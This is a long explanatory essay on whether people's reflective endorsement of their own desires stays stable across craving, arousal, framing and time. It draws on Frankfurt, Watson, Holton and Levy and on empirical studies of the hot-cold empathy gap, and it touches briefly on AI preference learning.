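# Instability of reflective endorsement across emotional states, framing and time

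## What is reflective endorsement, and what would make it unstable?

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of one of their own desires, choices or outcomes after stepping back to assess it. A smoker reaching for a cigarette wants it, but if asked on a quiet evening whether she is glad to have that desire, she may say she would rather be rid of it. Many philosophers consider such answers the best guide to what a person truly wants, and the idea also appeals to people who want AI systems to serve users' real wishes rather than their lapses.

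The guide is useful only if the answers hold reasonably steady. Suppose the smoker disowns the want on the quiet evening, approves of it at a party on Saturday and disowns it again at breakfast. Stepping back has then produced two verdicts, and something other than stepping back has to decide between them. An endorsement is unstable when it changes with the person's emotional state, the wording of the question or the mere passage of time, while the facts that bear on it stay the same. (If she changes her view because a doctor shows her a scan of her lungs, she has learned something, which is a different matter.)

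### Three addicts

The standard account comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the drug. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a second-order volition when the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He shows why the extra term is necessary with the example of a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel the craving for a narcotic, because he thinks it would help him understand his patients. The physician doesn't want to act on the craving, and may even make sure he cannot get the drug, so he has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in its favour.

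Frankfurt then imagines three addicts with the same physiological condition, all of whom take the drug when the craving comes. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to govern what he does. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would take steps to revive it. The wanton has no second-order volitions. He may be clever about finding the drug, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him. Frankfurt also counts non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks adults sometimes act as wantons too.

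The account separates how strong a desire is from whether it is the person's own. The unwilling addict always gives in to his craving, yet he can coherently say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, because he has sided against it. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, went further and argued that a desire by itself gives a person no reason to satisfy it, only the problem of whether to accept or disown it. He imagines a father who has a sudden impulse to kill a son he loves. On Frankfurt's view, the impulse gives the father no reason at all to kill his son, because he does not accept it. It would be absurd to say that he has a weak reason which his better reasons outweigh.

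A person can have a second-order volition without considered approval. Frankfurt concedes in a footnote to the 1971 paper that someone may form one capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, and in the later lectures he counts weary resignation as acceptance, as well as a warm welcome. More may also belong to a person than their considered verdicts. In *Reasons and Passions*, Scanlon (2002) describes a husband who firmly judges that his wife's feelings matter but has to remind himself to consider them. She would reasonably prefer a husband who thought of them unprompted, and Scanlon concludes that spontaneous reactions are attributable to a person too. An example on the Experimental Philosophy Blog reverses the addict's case with a woman who wishes she could lose her aversion to heroin and fit in with her friends. It raises the question of whether that aversion really falls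 outside her true self.

### What behaviour leaves out

The three addicts pose a practical problem for an AI system that learns what people want by watching them. The usual technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from behaviour, meaning a numerical scoring of outcomes under which the behaviour would make sense. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, point out that the method assumes the person acts approximately optimally, which is false of anyone who is still learning how to get what they want. The assumption is also false of the unwilling addict, who knows how to get what he wants but does something else. Given only a record of drug-taking, a system that made this assumption would assign all three addicts the same reward function and infer that they like the drug.

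*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. The paper's model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that can lead a person who prefers a larger, later reward to switch to a smaller, earlier one as it draws near. The model can therefore represent a smoker who prefers to quit. But allowing for false beliefs and impatience also makes behaviour harder to interpret, because a few actions are often consistent with more than one set of preferences. The human judges in the study also came up with several explanations for the same actions.

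A fuller record would help somewhat, because the unwilling addict's visits to clinics would identify him. But the willing addict and the wanton would still look alike until the craving faded and the willing addict tried to get it back. To tell them apart before then, the system needs information about whether the person endorses the desire, which is the case for including endorsement in such systems.

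### The regress

However, a second-order desire is still a desire, so why should it have authority over the first-order desires it concerns? In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asked whether a person could be a wanton about their second-order volitions, having them without caring which prevailed. If so, bringing them into the addict's conflict only adds more competing desires. A third-order desire supporting the second-order one would raise the same question, and so would a fourth-order desire.

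Frankfurt anticipated this difficulty in the 1971 paper. He answered that a person can identify decisively with a first-order desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this was an arbitrary refusal to continue rather than an answer. In his own account, authority comes from judgements of worth rather than from a hierarchy of desires, and second-order volitions follow from those judgements. He argued that people usually start by asking which course of action is worth taking, not which of their desires they would like to act on. Once they have judged an action best, they have the same grounds for wanting to be moved by the desire to perform it.

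In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt tried to show that a decisive commitment need not be arbitrary. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll, 2004) reconstructs his argument, which rests on an analogy with arithmetic. Someone checking a calculation could go on checking forever, but at some point they accept the result without reservation, believing that any further accurate check would confirm it. Stopping there is reasonable because no conflict or doubt remains. A person who commits to a desire without reservation has a similar reason to stop questioning it.

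But people also make decisions they are not at ease with, and by 1992, in *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt had replaced decision with satisfaction in his account. Peeters (2016) explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that satisfaction in this sense is a state of the whole psychic system in which it has no tendency to change. It requires no belief, feeling of approval or intention to leave things alone. The regress ends because satisfaction adds no further attitude that could itself need endorsement.

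This solution lets in some odd cases. Rostbøll objects that a person may simply find themselves satisfied, which sounds much like the wanton. Frankfurt's answer is that the lack of interest in change must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with them. Rostbøll doesn't see how anyone could evaluate their condition without taking a stance on it, which satisfaction was not supposed to require. Peeters adds that a depressed or bored person could also count as satisfied. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, thinks the account fails because it rests on the attitudes people take to their own desires. Li (2012), in *Second-Order Volition and Conflict between Desires*, argues that Frankfurt misdescribed the unwilling addict, because a conflict between desires is really a conflict between second-order volitions. If Li is right, a person's endorsements can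 conflict even at a single moment.

Neither of Frankfurt's replies implies that an endorsement will last. A person who commits decisively expects, at the time, that later reviews will agree, but they may be wrong. People who check a sum carefully converge because the sum has a correct answer, but whether careful reviews of a desire also converge is an empirical question that the analogy with arithmetic can't settle. Satisfaction is even more clearly a person's state at one time, and Frankfurt says explicitly that a person can be satisfied and still find some change acceptable.

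In his 2004 lectures, Frankfurt says explicitly that willing freely means that the self is harmoniously integrated "at that time". He attributes coherence across time to caring, which involves wanting to go on wanting something. A man may be willing to flick a crumb off the table and not mind if the wish to do so vanished. If he cared about it, he would feel the desire's fading as a lapse and try to refresh it. But caring is still a disposition to sustain a desire, and it can fail. Frankfurt adds that people cannot stop loving something simply by deciding to. However, a love that they cannot end by decision may still end because of an illness or over the course of ten years.

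### Four ways for an answer to change

Most of the worry about instability concerns hot and cold states. A hot state is one with strong craving, arousal, pain, hunger or emotion, and a cold state is one without it. Watson noticed that some desires "colour" a person's evaluations for as long as they are present. Only then does the person incline to call the thing they desire worthwhile, and in a cool moment they are likely to regret having come under that influence. (A change under temptation in what a person judges best now goes by the name of judgment shift.)

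Watson also described a harmless case, in which a person thinks it worthwhile to eat when hungry, and thinks so even when full. Someone who eats before lunch and refuses food after it may therefore have endorsed the same thing all day. Watson defined a person's values as the principles and ends they would articulate in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment. That definition may be right, but it makes the cold state authoritative by stipulation, so it cannot count as evidence that cold endorsements are truer.

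Suppose a woman tells a researcher on Monday that she does not want to drink on Friday, but then orders a whisky on Friday. At least four things could explain this.

She may have ticked the wrong box. This is random error, and she would have given the other answer if the researcher had asked again a minute later. Over many questions, slips like this go in both directions and do not vary with her mood.

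Alternatively, her desire changed and her endorsement did not. On Monday she had no craving and disapproved of her drinking. On Friday she has the craving and gives in to it, but still disapproves while she drinks. Scanlon points out that something can still seem to be a reason after a person has judged that it is not. When he is annoyed with a colleague, the fact that an incident makes the colleague look bad can seem a good reason to raise it at a department meeting, even though Scanlon knows on reflection that it is a poor one. What seems to him to be a reason may change with his annoyance while his judgement stays the same.

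In a third version of the story, her endorsement itself has changed. While she feels the craving, she thinks the misgivings she had on Monday were silly, and she wants this desire to be the one she acts on.

She may instead have made a wrong prediction. On Monday she had a hangover and could not imagine wanting a drink by the end of the week. She has never objected to drinking when she feels like it, but she failed to foresee that she would feel like it on Friday. The tendency to misjudge in one state what one will want or do in another is called the hot-cold empathy gap.

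These can combine, since a person may foresee a craving but not that they will approve of it. They call for different remedies. Rechecking the form would fix the slip, and a better forecast would bring Monday's answer into line with Friday's. If her endorsement has changed, there may be no mistake to correct, because she and her earlier self disagree. The whisky is the same in every version, so a study that records only the order measures her choice but doesn't show whether she endorses it.

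### Asking about endorsement itself

The most direct measure is a meta-choice, a person's statement of what they would want themselves to choose in a given situation. But people can state a meta-choice without being committed to it. Frankfurt grants that people deceive themselves about their second-order desires as readily as about their first-order ones. Peeters imagines a student who is jealous of a rival's higher grade and sides with his own wish to offer congratulations, perhaps because he does not want to look like a bad loser. A meta-choice also reflects the person's state at the time, and it may be a constructed preference, one they form while answering.

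A researcher can instead show people their earlier choices, point out where they conflict, and let them revise. This catches slips well, and in practice it is the closest method to the checking of a calculation that Frankfurt describes. It works badly when the person's state has changed in between. Someone who made a choice while hungry and revises it after lunch may have lost their appetite without reconsidering anything. Some people will also revise because they dislike looking inconsistent.

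Frankfurt's physician makes sure he cannot get the drug, and only then cultivates a craving for it. He is using a commitment device, a way of limiting one's own later options. Someone who accepts such a limit despite the drawbacks probably means what they say about their desires. A refusal is harder to interpret. An addict who hates his craving but underestimates it will see no need to lock the drug away, and a patient may disapprove of her craving for painkillers and still want the pills within reach in case of real pain.

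That leaves regret or approval after the event, when the person knows how things turned out. Regret is ambiguous. If the woman in the bar regrets her whisky because of the headache, she has judged the consequence but perhaps not the desire, and she might have been content with the same evening if she had slept better. Approval is a worse guide, because the choice itself may have produced it. Rostbøll suggests that a willing addict may have adapted his second-order volition to a craving he could not resist, and such an addict would report no regret.

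## How much do craving and arousal change what people value?

The woman who said on Monday that she did not want to drink on Friday may simply have misjudged how much she would want to by then. The economist George Loewenstein built a theory around this kind of mistake. He calls hunger, thirst, fear and drug craving visceral factors, meaning bodily states that change what a person wants for as long as they last. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, summarise his claim that people underestimate or ignore the effect of any visceral factor they do not feel when they make a decision. Most people know from experience what hunger is like, but after a good lunch they lack a sense of how much it will matter to them when it returns.

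The gap occurs in both directions. People who feel no craving (a "cold" state) underestimate how much a later craving (a "hot" state) will influence them. People in the middle of a craving overestimate how stable their current preferences are, so they plan as if they will still want the same things later.

*The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) lists earlier experiments in which people's current state affected their predictions of what they would feel or want. People who had just exercised expected thirst to bother them more, if they were lost without food or water, than people who were about to exercise. Hungry people expected to want spaghetti for breakfast more than people who had eaten did, although current hunger is a poor guide to what anyone will want at breakfast. Curiosity can also change what people choose. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen) describes an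 experiment in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who chose after it had made them curious.

The best-known experiments on drug craving test how well people who are not craving predict what they will want when they are. There is also some evidence of errors in the other direction. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* (2022) cites a finding that smokers who are craving overestimate how much they will want to smoke in future.

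In nearly all this work, researchers ask people to put a price on something or to predict what they would do. These tasks measure valuation and prediction, not endorsement, since Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts could name the same price for a dose. The findings matter to endorsement indirectly, because a person who steps back to assess a desire has to imagine having it. If a smoker who isn't craving a cigarette imagines a weaker craving than the one she will actually have, she has not yet judged the real one.

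### Pricing a dose five days ahead

In *Altered States* (2007), Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 13 abstinent heroin addicts for eight weeks to measure the gap. Jarrett (2007) describes the study in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*. The patients took buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, on a controlled schedule, and had cravings just before a scheduled dose but not just after it.

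In each of these states the patients made real choices between various sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine, which they would receive in five days on top of their regular one. The researchers timed the delivery so that the next regular dose would be overdue when the extra one arrived. Patients could therefore expect to be craving that day, whichever state they were in when they chose.

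Patients put a median value of $60 on a dose delayed by five days when they were craving, and $35 when they had just taken their medication. In another part of the study, craving patients put a median value of $75 on an extra dose they could have immediately. Among craving patients, the delay therefore lowered the median value by $15. Relieving the craving lowered it by another $25, although the dose was the same and patients would be in the same condition when they received it.

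Of the two delayed prices, the one given by patients who were not craving was fairly clearly the mistake. The patients were going to be craving when the dose came, so the best guide to what it would be worth to them is the $75 they would pay while craving, and the craving patients came much closer to that figure. But they may have been right by luck. They may simply have assumed that they would feel the same later, which happened to be true. The same assumption would have led them to overvalue a dose due on a day when they were comfortable.

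Thirteen people is a small sample, but each answered in both states, so the cravers weren't simply a different sort of patient. Ariely and Loewenstein also cite an earlier result of similar size. Heroin addicts who had just received a maintenance dose valued an extra dose, to be given a week later, about half as highly as those who answered an hour earlier, before their dose.

### What smokers fail to foresee

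The patients in the buprenorphine study had no chance to correct their predictions, but Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) gave their participants one in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*. They recruited 98 smokers. All of them smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no interest in quitting (Yong, 2008, *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings*).

The researchers assigned the smokers to three groups. The hot group went without cigarettes for 12 hours before the first session, which the researchers confirmed with a breath test, and then lit a cigarette and held it without smoking. The cold group smoked until the session began and held a roll of tape. Both groups learned that they would abstain for 12 hours before a second session and hold a lit cigarette there. They then predicted the smallest payment they would accept at that session to wait five more minutes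 before smoking. At the second session, when everyone was craving a cigarette, they could revise this figure. A comparison group attended only the second session, so its members had no earlier prediction to stick to or revise.

At the second session, the cold group raised its price significantly, while the hot group lowered its price slightly. According to *Trouble Quitting?*, a University of Pittsburgh press release on the study, nearly half of the cold smokers and a quarter of the hot smokers asked for more than they had predicted.

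A quarter of the smokers who made their predictions during a strong craving also guessed too low, and being in a cold state cannot explain their error. Some people will always name a different price when asked again. If the same proportion of the cold group would have raised their price anyway, the empathy gap explains the low predictions of under a quarter of the cold smokers. The effect is a real tendency in the group, but more than half of the cold smokers did not underpredict at all.

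These smokers are also an unusually clear case of misprediction. They had no plans to quit, so there is little reason to think that they disapproved of their smoking in the first session and approved of it in the second. They wanted to smoke both times and were wrong about how badly. The researchers extend this to people who do want to quit, who usually make that decision when they are not craving and may then accept an invitation to a smoky party that they should have turned down. Such a smoker could hold a steady view of her habit and still fail to quit because she had prepared for weaker cravings.

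### Craving as a multiplier

Both of those studies compare a state with craving to a state without, so they do not show how craving changes value. It might raise the value of everything, as general restlessness would, or only the value of the drug and things connected with it. The increase might be a fixed amount for each thing or proportional to its value without craving.

Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, tried to separate these possibilities with 29 patients at a methadone clinic. Each patient rated 40 ordinary snacks and consumer goods, including how strongly each one made them think of using heroin or other drugs. The researchers used these ratings to choose 12 items for each patient, ranging from no association with drugs to a strong one. They chose the items so that the drug-related ones were neither more nor less desirable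 in general than the rest.

The patients then bid real money, from $0 to $15, for one, three, five or eight units of each item. They did this in two sessions, one shortly after taking methadone and the other about a day after their last dose, and rated their craving repeatedly throughout. At the end of each session, the researchers picked one bid at random and ran an auction on it, so a patient might win the items. This gave patients a reason to bid what an item was worth to them at that moment.

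On average, patients bid less for an item the more it reminded them of drugs. The researchers put this as a slope of −1.95. Since the ratings ran from 0 to 1, an item at the top of the scale for drug-relatedness drew a bid $1.95 lower than one at the bottom. The slope became less negative when a patient's craving rose above their own average:

slope on drug-relatedness = −1.95 + 1.21 × (rise in the patient's own craving)

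If a patient's craving rises by half the length of the scale and nothing else in the model changes, the slope moves by 1.21 × 0.5, or about 0.6, to roughly −1.35. The patient then bids about $1.35 less for the most drug-related item than for the least drug-related one. The aversion is about a third weaker but has not become a preference. Craving would have to rise by 1.6, more than the whole scale, to bring the slope to zero. For the same difference in craving, the slope differed more between patients than between moments. A patient whose average craving was half a scale higher than another's had a slope about 1.3 less negative, so the aversion may have come close to vanishing in the patients who craved most.

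Craving raised the amount patients were willing to pay for all goods, but especially for drug-related ones. The researchers report an effect on drug-related goods but not on equally desirable alternatives, yet their model also includes a general craving term of +0.71 that applies to every item. With craving up by half the scale, bids rise by about $0.36 for an item with no connection to drugs and by about $0.96 for the most drug-related one. When the researchers accounted for whether the patient had recently had methadone, the general term rose to 1.57 and the drug-specific term fell to 0.80.

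As for the form of the change, the different quantities were there to test it. If craving added a fixed premium, a patient might pay a dollar more for one chocolate bar and a dollar more for eight. If craving multiplied value by, say, 1.2, then a $1 bid would rise by 20 cents and a $5 bid by a full dollar. Biernacki and colleagues found the second pattern, with craving raising bids for drug-related goods most when there were more units on offer. They also fitted a curve to each patient's bids,

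value = ω × quantity^α

in which ω sets the overall height of the curve and α sets how sharply it bends. Higher craving went with a higher ω for drug-related items and no detectable change in α. They take this to mean that a craving patient values goods by the same process as before but with the volume turned up on some of them. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence that craving favours drug-related goods. The curve-fitting was exploratory, and both results only just reached statistical significance. But the same pattern had appeared in the group's earlier work on healthy people craving a particular snack, who paid more for that snack and for similar ones. In that study half of the effect had worn off in less than an hour.

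Other research also supports the claim that craving raises what people will pay. Biernacki and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Acuff and colleagues on alcohol, nicotine and other addictive goods, and summarise the earlier research as showing that people who are craving a drug will buy it at higher prices and consume more of it when it is free. Many of those studies used imaginary purchases.

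The negative slope may reflect disapproval, but nobody asked the patients why they bid as they did. They had sought treatment and might have wanted nothing to do with things that reminded them of heroin. The researchers attribute the slope to the patients' motivation to recover. If that is right, something like an endorsement was still affecting the bids during a craving. We can't tell from the bids whether craving also caused a judgment shift.

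### Sexual arousal

Ariely and Loewenstein looked for similar changes in people with no addiction. They recruited 35 male undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, and gave them laptops with questions to answer in private. In the aroused condition, the men looked at erotic photographs and masturbated, and the program accepted answers only while they reported arousal of at least 75 out of 100. Eleven of the men answered only in an unaroused state, so the main results come from the 24 who answered in both states, at least a day apart.

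There were 33 questions. Twenty concerned the appeal of various sexual partners and activities, five concerned dubious ways of getting a date into bed, and eight concerned contraception and infection. The men moved a marker along a line from "no" (0) through "possibly" (50) to "yes" (100). These are some of the average answers:

| Question, in brief | Not aroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Is just kissing frustrating? | 41 | 69 |
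| Would you encourage a date to drink to improve your chances? | 46 | 63 |
| Would you keep trying after a date said no? | 20 | 45 |
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws early? | 92 | 92 |

Arousal significantly raised the answers to all but three of the questions about appeal and to all five about dubious behaviour. It had no overall effect on the answers to the eight questions about unsafe sex, but that average means little because the researchers expected some of those answers to rise and others to fall. The answers to all four questions about condoms shifted towards using them less.

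The last row of the table matters for what counts as instability, because the men knew the risk of pregnancy equally well in both conditions but gave it a different weight relative to everything else. They learned nothing between sessions that could justify the new answers.

However, the questions were about what men would do or enjoy, so a man who said he would keep trying after a refusal may not think this acceptable or want to be someone who does it. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the answers men gave when aroused are closer to how they behave when aroused, but they observed no behaviour and say they cannot tell. Neither predicting behaviour more accurately nor being given calmly makes an answer wiser.

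Imhoff and Schmidt (2014), in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, had a more basic worry, that some of the aroused men might have answered carelessly. These men had a harder task, since they had to switch between photographs, an arousal gauge and the questions while keeping themselves aroused. If some of them stopped paying attention and clicked more or less at random, their answers would drift towards the middle of the scale. On the questions where Ariely and Loewenstein expected an increase, the average was about 36 in the unaroused state and about 53 in the aroused state, a rise that careless clicking might produce.

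The original data contain some evidence that carelessness doesn't explain all of the changes. Careless men would also have answered the question about pregnancy differently, but the average there stayed at 92. Random clicking also cannot push the average answer about kissing past the middle of the scale to 69. But it could explain part of the change on other questions, including the fall in the answers about condoms from 88 to 69.

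Imhoff and Schmidt ran two laboratory experiments, with 84 and 86 students, who listened to either erotic or neutral stories. They asked the students questions from the original study, as well as questions about non-sexual behaviour that people usually restrain because of what others might think. In both experiments, the erotic stories raised only the answers to the sexual questions, for women as well as men. Carelessness or a general loss of restraint should have raised both sets of answers.

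Imhoff and Schmidt's results are weaker when the participants they excluded are restored. They left out people who heard the erotic stories without becoming aroused and people who reported arousal without hearing them. This removed 16 people from the first experiment and 19 from the second, around a fifth of each sample. With everyone included, the effect was only just significant in the first experiment and not significant in the second (p = .11). The full samples are the better test because people who respond readily to an erotic story may be less inhibited to begin with. If only they remain in the aroused group, the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to arousal. Imhoff and Schmidt make the same objection to earlier studies that only measured arousal.

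They also used only the questions on which the original study had found its largest differences, which would tend to make a repeat look disappointing even if the effect is real. And their participants were much less aroused, so one would expect a weaker effect. In the first experiment, those who heard the erotic stories rated their arousal at about 32 out of 100 on average, less than half of what the Berkeley men had to reach before they could answer.

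*Love on the Brain*, a thesis that repeated the Berkeley study with 91 men and women, also found that arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in the original. Some participants watched explicit videos, while others watched clips meant to make them angry or amused or to leave them neutral. Physiological measures of arousal did not match how aroused people said they were, which is a problem for the Berkeley study because it relied on the men's own reports. Arousal probably does change what people say they would do, but the Berkeley study's differences of 20 points and more, from 24 young men, are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

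### Imagined and real choices

All of these answers about sex concerned imaginary encounters. That could matter a good deal if Loewenstein is right, because someone who only imagines an experience is in a cold state toward it. Kang and Camerer tested this idea with disgust. They showed 27 people pictures of 50 foods that most people find unpleasant, such as pigs' feet, canned oysters and a large dollop of wasabi, and asked how much they would pay, from $0 to $4, to avoid eating each one.

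Everyone went through the foods twice. The first time, they only imagined that they might have to eat one. The second time, they knew that the computer would pick one food and set a random price for avoiding it. Anyone who had bid at least that price paid it and didn't have to eat the food, while everyone else had to eat two or three spoonfuls. A person's bid determined whether they paid but not how much, so they couldn't gain by bidding less than avoiding the food was worth to them.

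The average bid was $1.63 when the choice was imaginary and $1.92 when it was real. This is the reverse of what usually happens with pleasant goods, for which people tend to name higher prices when they don't have to pay. Kang and Camerer explain the reversal by supposing that people in an imaginary choice underestimate two things at once, the pain of paying (x) and the unpleasantness of eating the food (y). If w is what a person will pay to escape, then the error in w is approximately

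Δw ≈ (∂w/∂x)Δx + (∂w/∂y)Δy

where Δx and Δy are the two underestimates, and so are both negative. People pay less when paying hurts more, so underestimating that pain makes the imaginary bid too high. They pay more when the food is worse, so underestimating the disgust makes the bid too low. The imaginary bids were lower than the real ones, which implies that the error about disgust was the bigger of the two. That fits Loewenstein's account, since disgust is a visceral state and parting with a few dollars mostly is not.

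However, the gap of 29 cents is modest, and average imaginary and real bids across the 50 foods were highly correlated (0.91). People making imaginary bids knew quite well which foods they would hate most, but were somewhat wrong about how much they would pay to avoid them.

The imaginary round also always came first, so everyone had seen the foods before making a real bid. Kang and Camerer chose this order because they thought that people who had already faced the real thing would no longer imagine it in the ordinary way. They argue that repetition would tend to narrow a gap between the two sets of bids rather than create one. In their earlier work on pleasant goods, real and imaginary bids differed whichever came first. But this experiment cannot rule out that people bid more simply because they were seeing the same pigs' feet for the second time.

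Kang and Camerer scanned participants' brains throughout, hoping to see the hot state directly. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear and vigilance, was tied more closely to the size of the bid when the choice was real. Oddly, it was strongest for the least unpleasant foods. Kang and Camerer tentatively suggest that people who bid low had to face actually eating the food, whereas those who bid high expected to avoid it. If so, the scans detected people's anticipation of eating something mildly unpleasant, and the evidence for an empathy gap about disgust still comes mainly from the bids.

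## Do second-order desires change along with the craving?

The methadone patients' bids rose with their craving, which is consistent with two accounts of their attitude to it. In one, the patient resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who disapproves of his craving even as he gives in to it. In the other, he disapproves in the morning, approves by evening and disapproves again the next morning, so when he takes the drug he is doing what he thinks best at the time. Someone trying to act on the patient's reflective endorsement would have one judgment to follow in the first case and two conflicting judgments in the second.

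Philosophers have mostly asked whether the person's judgement of what is best changes with the craving. That judgement is close to endorsement but not the same. If Watson is right that second-order volitions follow from judgements of worth, a change of judgement will usually bring a new volition. But the person can still wish not to have the desire at all. For example, a man may decide that a drink tonight is worth it and still wish he were not someone who wanted one.

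### Holton on temptation

The philosopher Richard Holton defends the second account for ordinary temptation. In his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he argues that a dieter who takes a doughnut has usually changed her mind and thinks, at that moment, that this one is worth it. Holton believes this kind of judgment shift is far more common than akrasia, which is acting against what one currently judges best.

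Holton's main evidence is an experiment by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, which May (2009) describes in *Review of Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. Children could have a sweet they liked less straight away or wait for one they preferred. When they thought the two sweets were close in value, strong temptation tended to make them think less of the one they were waiting for. But May points out that the children only marked down their favourite and did not reverse their ranking. Holton's claim that the full shift typically happens by the time people give in goes beyond this finding. Karniol and Miller also measured how much the children valued the sweets, not whether the children endorsed their desires.

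As a further limit, Holton's 2003 paper *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* mentions that thinking about the reward for waiting appeared to strengthen people's resolve when that reward seemed much larger than the alternative. The choice between heroin and keeping one's family may resemble that case more than a choice between two similar sweets.

Holton attributes the shift to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash. The dieter notices that she is about to give in, dislikes the thought of doing what she considers worse, and decides that it isn't worse after all. Ferrero (2012), reviewing Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, points out that this explanation is Holton's own conjecture, which Karniol and Miller did not test. He also asks why the dieter doesn't relieve the discomfort by deciding that she won't give in. He suggests that attention alone may explain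 the shift, since a person who keeps looking at a doughnut will mostly think of points in its favour.

Holton's 2009 book gives a different account of addiction. In animals, drugs can separate wanting something from liking it, and he suggests that in human addicts wanting becomes separate from judging. On this account, the case against the drug is so strong that the addict feels no pressure to reconsider it. She relieves the dissonance by coming to believe that she cannot resist. This is again the unwilling addict. Ferrero objects that Holton offers only a sketch and never explains how judging is related to liking.

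### Levy's argument from planning

Neil Levy (2018), in *Addiction*, thinks that addicts' judgements shift too. He considers people who have sincerely resolved to stop, and who may have moved house or paid for expensive treatment. Some of their lapses are impulsive, such as accepting an offered drink, and he accepts that habit or poor self-control explains these. But many take planning. The person has to find money, invent a story for their family or employer and get hold of the drug, and may not take it until hours or days after setting out. Levy's argument covers only these planned lapses, and he doesn't estimate what share of all lapses they make up.

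He then argues that irresistible urges cannot explain such behaviour. Addicts respond to the price of drugs, and alcoholics still respond to the price of alcohol after a first drink. Withdrawal doesn't explain it either, because people lapse months or years after their last dose, and some addicts may go through withdrawal deliberately so that a smaller dose will work again. This evidence shows that addicts respond to reasons while they pursue a drug, but not that they think they ought to pursue it, since Frankfurt's unwilling addict could also compare prices.

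Levy argues that a lapsing addict's planning is best explained by the addict's approval of the goal. On his view, people who take a long series of steps towards a goal, and adjust them as circumstances change, have usually judged it worth pursuing all things considered. He compares the addict to someone who buys bread and toasts it because toast would be nice.

This is the weakest step in the argument, because an intention could organise the same steps. Holton thinks people can choose without judging what is best, and even against their judgement. So someone could choose to use a drug and plan it competently while thinking it a mistake. The psychologist Agnes Moors suggests another possibility in the Brains Blog discussion *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*. A smoker who knows that smoking is bad for her may smoke because her goal of relieving stress has outweighed her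 goal of staying healthy. If so, an addict's planning is evidence that the drug serves one of their goals, but not that they approve of using it overall.

Addicts' own reports may not settle the question. Levy warns in the same discussion that people often learn what they judge best by noticing what they are inclined to say, so they may report a moral or prudential opinion and mistake it for their overall judgement. An addict who says "I know I shouldn't" on the way to the dealer therefore doesn't refute Levy's view. But the same doubt applies to the resolution she made while abstinent, which Levy takes to express her real judgement at the time.

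Levy concludes that the person's judgement oscillates, favouring abstinence for weeks and then the drug for an evening. This requires the two judgements to conflict, and they may not. Resolutions have unspoken exceptions. For example, it isn't usually considered weak to skip a morning run because one's partner is ill. Levy says that addicts exploit such exceptions, telling themselves that the day has been especially stressful or that refusing would hurt a friend. Someone who reasons like this may still believe that she should abstain, except tonight. Levy also suspects that she might have kept her resolution if she had had no excuse. If he is right, her general disapproval was still affecting her during the lapse, because otherwise she would not have needed an excuse.

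### Dopamine and belief

Levy explains the shift through the brain's dopamine system. When researchers gave monkeys an unexpected squirt of juice, their dopamine spiked. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or tone came before the juice, the spike occurred at the signal instead of at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, dopamine fell below its resting level. The spike therefore seems to track prediction error, the gap between what the animal expected and what it got.

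Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically, so each dose causes a spike even when the user fully expects it. On Levy's account, the dopamine system never learns the drug's real value, and anything associated with the drug still registers as a sign that the world is much better than expected. The brain reduces such prediction errors by revising its model of the world. Most revisions happen outside awareness, but a large error can change what the person consciously thinks.

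For example, an abstinent woman runs into someone she used to take drugs with and feels that an evening together would be fun, without knowing that the drugs are why. The friend takes her to an old haunt, where she meets stronger cues and revises her view again. She finally judges that using the drug would be best on this occasion.

In a note, Levy doubts whether anything in this system is malfunctioning. Some researchers have found that the dopamine response to drugs does adapt with repeated use, and that drug cues produce spikes no larger than other cues do. If so, the addict's shift would be the same kind as the dieter's, and something else would have to explain why addiction is so much worse.

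Predicting a reward is also different from judging that one ought to take it. The woman could correct her model by accepting that drugs are available tonight and still think that she shouldn't have any. Levy acknowledges on the Brains Blog that a prediction error can always be reduced in several ways, and that the evidence "underdetermines" his account.

The evidence on dopamine can even support the opposite view, that the desire changes with cues while the person's judgement stays the same. In *The Addict in Us all*, Dill and Holton (2014) adopt the incentive salience theory, on which dopamine produces desires directly, without any belief about how good the thing will be. Rats on amphetamines work harder for something even when it gives them no pleasure and they know it. Such a desire returns whenever the person meets a cue, whatever they now think of its object. Dill and Holton contrast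 it with wanting a new gadget, a desire that fades easily once the reviews turn out to be terrible. A heroin user can be certain that the drug will destroy everything she cares about and still crave it just as strongly.

### Is the addict a special case?

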